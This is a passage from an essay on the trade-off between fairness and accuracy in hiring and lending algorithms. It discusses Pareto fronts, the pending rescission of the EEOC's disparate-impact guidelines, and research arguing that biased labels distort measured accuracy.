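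The EEOC then added rescinding the guidelines to its regulatory agenda, with a final rule planned for November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December. The federal government's personnel office has already removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules, effective July 31. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026), NT Lakis expects that change to have little practical effect on private employers.

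Rescission would not abolish disparate-impact liability, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Federal agencies stopped enforcing it after a 2025 executive order, but private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns that the opinion does not free employers to stop monitoring their selection tools. National Law Review adds that courts may keep using the guidelines' validation principles, and that more states and cities are adding requirements such as bias audits of automated hiring tools.

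The larger threat to auditing may be the loss of records. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending employers' reports on the race and sex of their workforce. These reports cover current employees, so they can't show what share of applicants a model accepted. A separate EEOC plan would end the guidelines' requirement to keep records that show the effects of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Without such records, an outsider cannot calculate the four-fifths ratio or any other measure of the gap between groups.

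The constitutional argument could also affect both formulations of the training problem. The Office of Legal Counsel says that even race-neutral actions count as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. On that reasoning, it would not matter whether a developer put the racial gap into a constraint, a penalty or a second objective. But the opinion does not bind the courts.

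### The case for seeing the front first

A limit chosen without knowing how it affects accuracy can be too strict or too loose. In the loan example, a limit of 0.09 selects model B, while a limit of 0.08 selects model D, which makes five more mistakes per 100 applicants. A bank that picked 0.08 because it sounded reasonable might regret it. A limit of 0.18 would be too loose for a bank that preferred model B to model A.

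Liu and Vicente call the usual approach *a priori*, because the decision-maker states a preference before the optimisation begins. They object that this requires knowing in advance how large unfairness scores are, which varies between measures and datasets. With a Pareto front, the decision-maker chooses afterwards, or *a posteriori*. Kamani and colleagues also want a set of models to choose from, and define the "price of fairness" as the relative loss of accuracy compared with the most accurate model. This loss is 2.3% (0.02/0.86) for model B and 8.1% for model D.

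Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth made the argument for a general audience in their book *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), under the heading "From Parity to Pareto". *Ethical Algorithm Design*, their later summary of the book, explains why somebody has to state the goal explicitly. A trained model reliably does well only on what it was trained for, and minimising the average error favours the majority because minorities contribute less to the average. Kearns and Roth present differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about what a computation can reveal about any one person, as an example for fairness research to follow. It lets researchers map how much accuracy is lost at each level of privacy, and Kearns and Roth call the choice between those levels "a policy decision that has no universal answer".

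Plotting a Pareto front is harder for fairness than for privacy because researchers disagree about what to measure. Kearns and Roth acknowledge that several statistical definitions of fairness are incompatible. A front for demographic parity shows how much accuracy must be given up to achieve it, but a decision-maker who cares about equal opportunity may learn little from it.

The Pareto front also shows only some of the drawbacks of each model. Accuracy usually reflects the bank's interests, whereas the gap affects applicants, who take no part in comparing the models. If the bank sees that a smaller gap would lower accuracy by two points, it may start looking for reasons to tolerate the larger gap.

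Choosing after seeing results can also be legally risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than others. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. The Court still allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. A developer who compares models on old records, before scoring any real applicants, is closer to designing a test than to throwing out its results. The Office of Legal Counsel's broader reasoning makes that distinction harder to rely on.

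### Mapping the front and then fixing a limit

A regulator could combine the two approaches by mapping the Pareto front on past data, publishing it, and then setting a fairness limit that every later model must meet. The regulator would know how much accuracy each limit sacrifices on that data before choosing one, and firms could not renegotiate the limit after seeing their own results. This is possible because any model on the front solves a constrained problem for some limit.

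A limit chosen in this way already reflects a trade-off with accuracy, as someone who believes in a strict right will object, but many legal duties also originate in trade-offs. Legislators consider the cost of fire exits when they write a building code, yet a landlord still can't leave one out because it is expensive. A regulator who thinks some disparities are impermissible regardless of the loss in accuracy can first exclude the models that produce them, then use the Pareto front only to choose among the rest.

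The more serious difficulty is that the regulator depends on whoever produces the Pareto front. Suppose the bank shows the regulator only models A, C and E. Reducing the gap from 0.18 to 0.11 then seems to require giving up four points of accuracy, although model B would reduce it to 0.09 while giving up only two. A bank that wants a lax limit therefore has a reason not to search hard for better models. The regulator needs its own search, or at least a rule that lets outsiders submit models that dominate the bank's.

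The regulator would also have to leave a margin for sampling error. If the limit were exactly 0.09, model B's gap, the same model would fail whenever a new sample of applicants showed a gap of 0.10.

### What Pareto optimality leaves open

Dominance rules out a model when another is better on one objective and no worse on the other, but it settles few of the choices that matter. The five loan models form ten pairs, and one model dominates the other in only two of them. In the other eight, one model is more accurate and the other is fairer.

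The economist Amartya Sen made the classic objection to relying on Pareto optimality in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). A society in which some people live in luxury while others nearly starve can be Pareto optimal if nobody can help the starving without taking something from the rich. A change counts as an improvement under the Pareto criterion only if it harms no one, so the criterion gives no guidance on questions of distribution, where people's interests conflict.

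Sen's objection applies directly when the objectives are group losses. Adding unfairness as an objective does not solve this, because model A is on the Pareto front despite its large gap. Calling such a model "optimal" may make it sound more acceptable than it is.

The third step of the disparate-impact test has the same weakness, particularly as the Office of Legal Counsel reads it. An employer whose practice excludes most of one group would pass that step if every alternative were slightly less effective. The step rules out dominated practices and lets the employer choose among the rest. Under the Office's weak version of business necessity, the second step would rarely add much protection.

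Somebody therefore has to choose a point on the Pareto front, and mathematics can't determine who has the authority to do so. A bank's managers may decide how much of the bank's money to risk, but it is less clear why they should decide how much unequal treatment applicants must accept. A legislature has a better claim to make that decision, although legislatures rarely specify numbers. In the United States, agencies wrote the four-fifths guideline, and another administration can withdraw it. A developer who picks λ = 0.5 in a training script makes the same kind of decision without a public mandate.

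### Whether the conflict is real

The argument so far assumes that fairness reduces accuracy, and in some cases it must. The perfect lender from the earlier example violates demographic parity because a larger share of group 0 would repay. It can reach parity with the smallest loss of accuracy by accepting about 67 defaulters from group 1, which lowers its accuracy by almost seven percentage points. No algorithm can avoid this loss if the labels are right and the groups' repayment rates really differ.

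Labels are often wrong, however, or record something other than what matters. Kearns and Roth cite the use of arrests to measure crime and of medical costs to measure severity of illness. Police may arrest more people in a group they watch more closely, and sick people with poor access to care may have low medical bills. Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that accuracy is therefore always relative to a chosen, imperfect output variable, so adjusting for fairness need not reduce accuracy and can improve it.

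Adding a constraint can't raise the best achievable accuracy on a fixed set of labels, so "myth" is too strong a word for the measured trade-off. Cofone's argument is better understood as a reason to doubt that the measured accuracy is worth protecting.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) point out in *Unlocking Fairness* that researchers are inconsistent when they cite biased labels as a reason to build fair models, then use the same labels to judge the models' accuracy. In simulations where Wick and colleagues controlled the bias and could evaluate models on unbiased labels, the tension between fairness and accuracy disappeared, and the two sometimes improved together. But real developers lack unbiased labels, and the result depends on what the simulation assumes an unbiased world looks like.

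### When a constraint recovers the best classifier

In *Recovering from Biased Data* (2020), Blum and Stangl prove that a fairness constraint can correct certain kinds of bias. For example, suppose groups 0 and 1 each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are qualified. The model's inputs show who is qualified, but past managers wrongly recorded a random 60% of the qualified applicants in group 1 as unqualified. The training data therefore show 500 qualified applicants in group 0 and only 200 in group 1.

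| Model | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels | Recorded equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the qualified in group 0, reject all of group 1 | 90% | 75% | 1 |
| Accept the qualified in both groups | 85% | 100% | 0 |
| Reject everyone | 65% | 50% | 0 |

Ordinary training produces a model that rejects everyone in group 1, because most of that group's qualified applicants are recorded as negatives. Equal opportunity requires the same acceptance rate among recorded positives in both groups. The most accurate model that meets this requirement accepts the qualified applicants in both groups and makes no mistakes on the true labels.

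Defenders of a constraint can therefore argue, without appealing to rights, that weighing fairness against accuracy goes wrong when bias has distorted the measure of accuracy. A decision-maker who looked at the measured front would think that closing the gap lowers accuracy by five points, and might decline to close it, when closing it actually raises accuracy by 25 points.

The recovery works only under certain conditions. If managers had mislabelled 90% of group 1's qualified applicants, and group 1 were more than 1.25 times as large as group 0, rejecting everyone would be the most accurate way to satisfy the constraint on the recorded labels. The mislabelling must also be random, so that the recorded positives are representative of the people who are really qualified. If managers had rejected every qualified applicant from one neighbourhood, those people would be missing from the recorded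 positives, and the constraint would not protect them. A developer usually can't tell from the biased data alone which situation applies.

### Better data and small adjustments

Another explanation, from *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2020), is that the trade-off on existing data arises partly because information about the disadvantaged group is noisier. A bank might know less about applicants with short credit histories, for example, and so find it harder to tell which of them will repay. Dutta and colleagues prove that ideal data distributions exist on which a classifier can achieve both the best accuracy and equal opportunity. They also show that collecting more informative features can ease the trade-off on real data.

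This gives the bank a reason to improve its data, but until it does, it must assess applicants with a model for which the trade-off is real. Collecting better information also creates burdens, some of which fall on the people the bank investigates more closely.

In *Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) measured the trade-off in models for education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. The models selected which people or buildings should receive limited help or attention. Adjusting the selections after training made them substantially fairer with a negligible loss of accuracy.

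Moderate changes near a cut-off may reduce accuracy only slightly, because many people there have similar scores. Suppose a programme has 500 places, and fairness requires it to replace 50 of the people it would have chosen. If those 50 have an average 52% chance of needing help and their replacements have a 48% chance, the programme would be expected to reach two fewer people in need, and its precision would fall by 0.4 percentage points.

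These results come from particular problems, models and definitions of fairness. They do not contradict the seven-point loss of accuracy for the perfect lender, where the people on either side of the decision differ completely. But they make it unreasonable to assume a large loss without measuring it, which is a reason to draw the Pareto front even for someone who intends to impose a fairness limit.

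### Objections to the trade-off framing

In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) argue that the whole line of research relies on assumptions that researchers rarely defend: that accuracy and fairness are inherently opposed, that mathematical equality is an adequate model of fairness, that both can be measured without regard to history, and that gathering more data about marginalised people is a reasonable remedy. Work based on these assumptions can produce new unfairness even when it is meant to reduce it.

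Multi-objective optimisation does not assume that fairness and accuracy conflict. If one model is best on both objectives, the Pareto front shrinks to a single point, and the developer discovers that no trade-off exists. A penalty weight, by contrast, fixes an exchange rate between the two objectives before anyone knows whether a trade-off is necessary.

The objection about history is harder to answer. A front drawn from biased labels can show a conflict between fairness and accuracy that does not exist, as in the hiring example, and improving the algorithm will not reveal the error. The same bias can distort a constraint calculated from those labels, although for some kinds of bias the constraint still leads to the right model. Developers can redraw the front under different assumptions about how many labels are wrong and check whether fairness still appears to reduce accuracy. They need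 evidence about how past decision-makers behaved to judge which assumptions are plausible.
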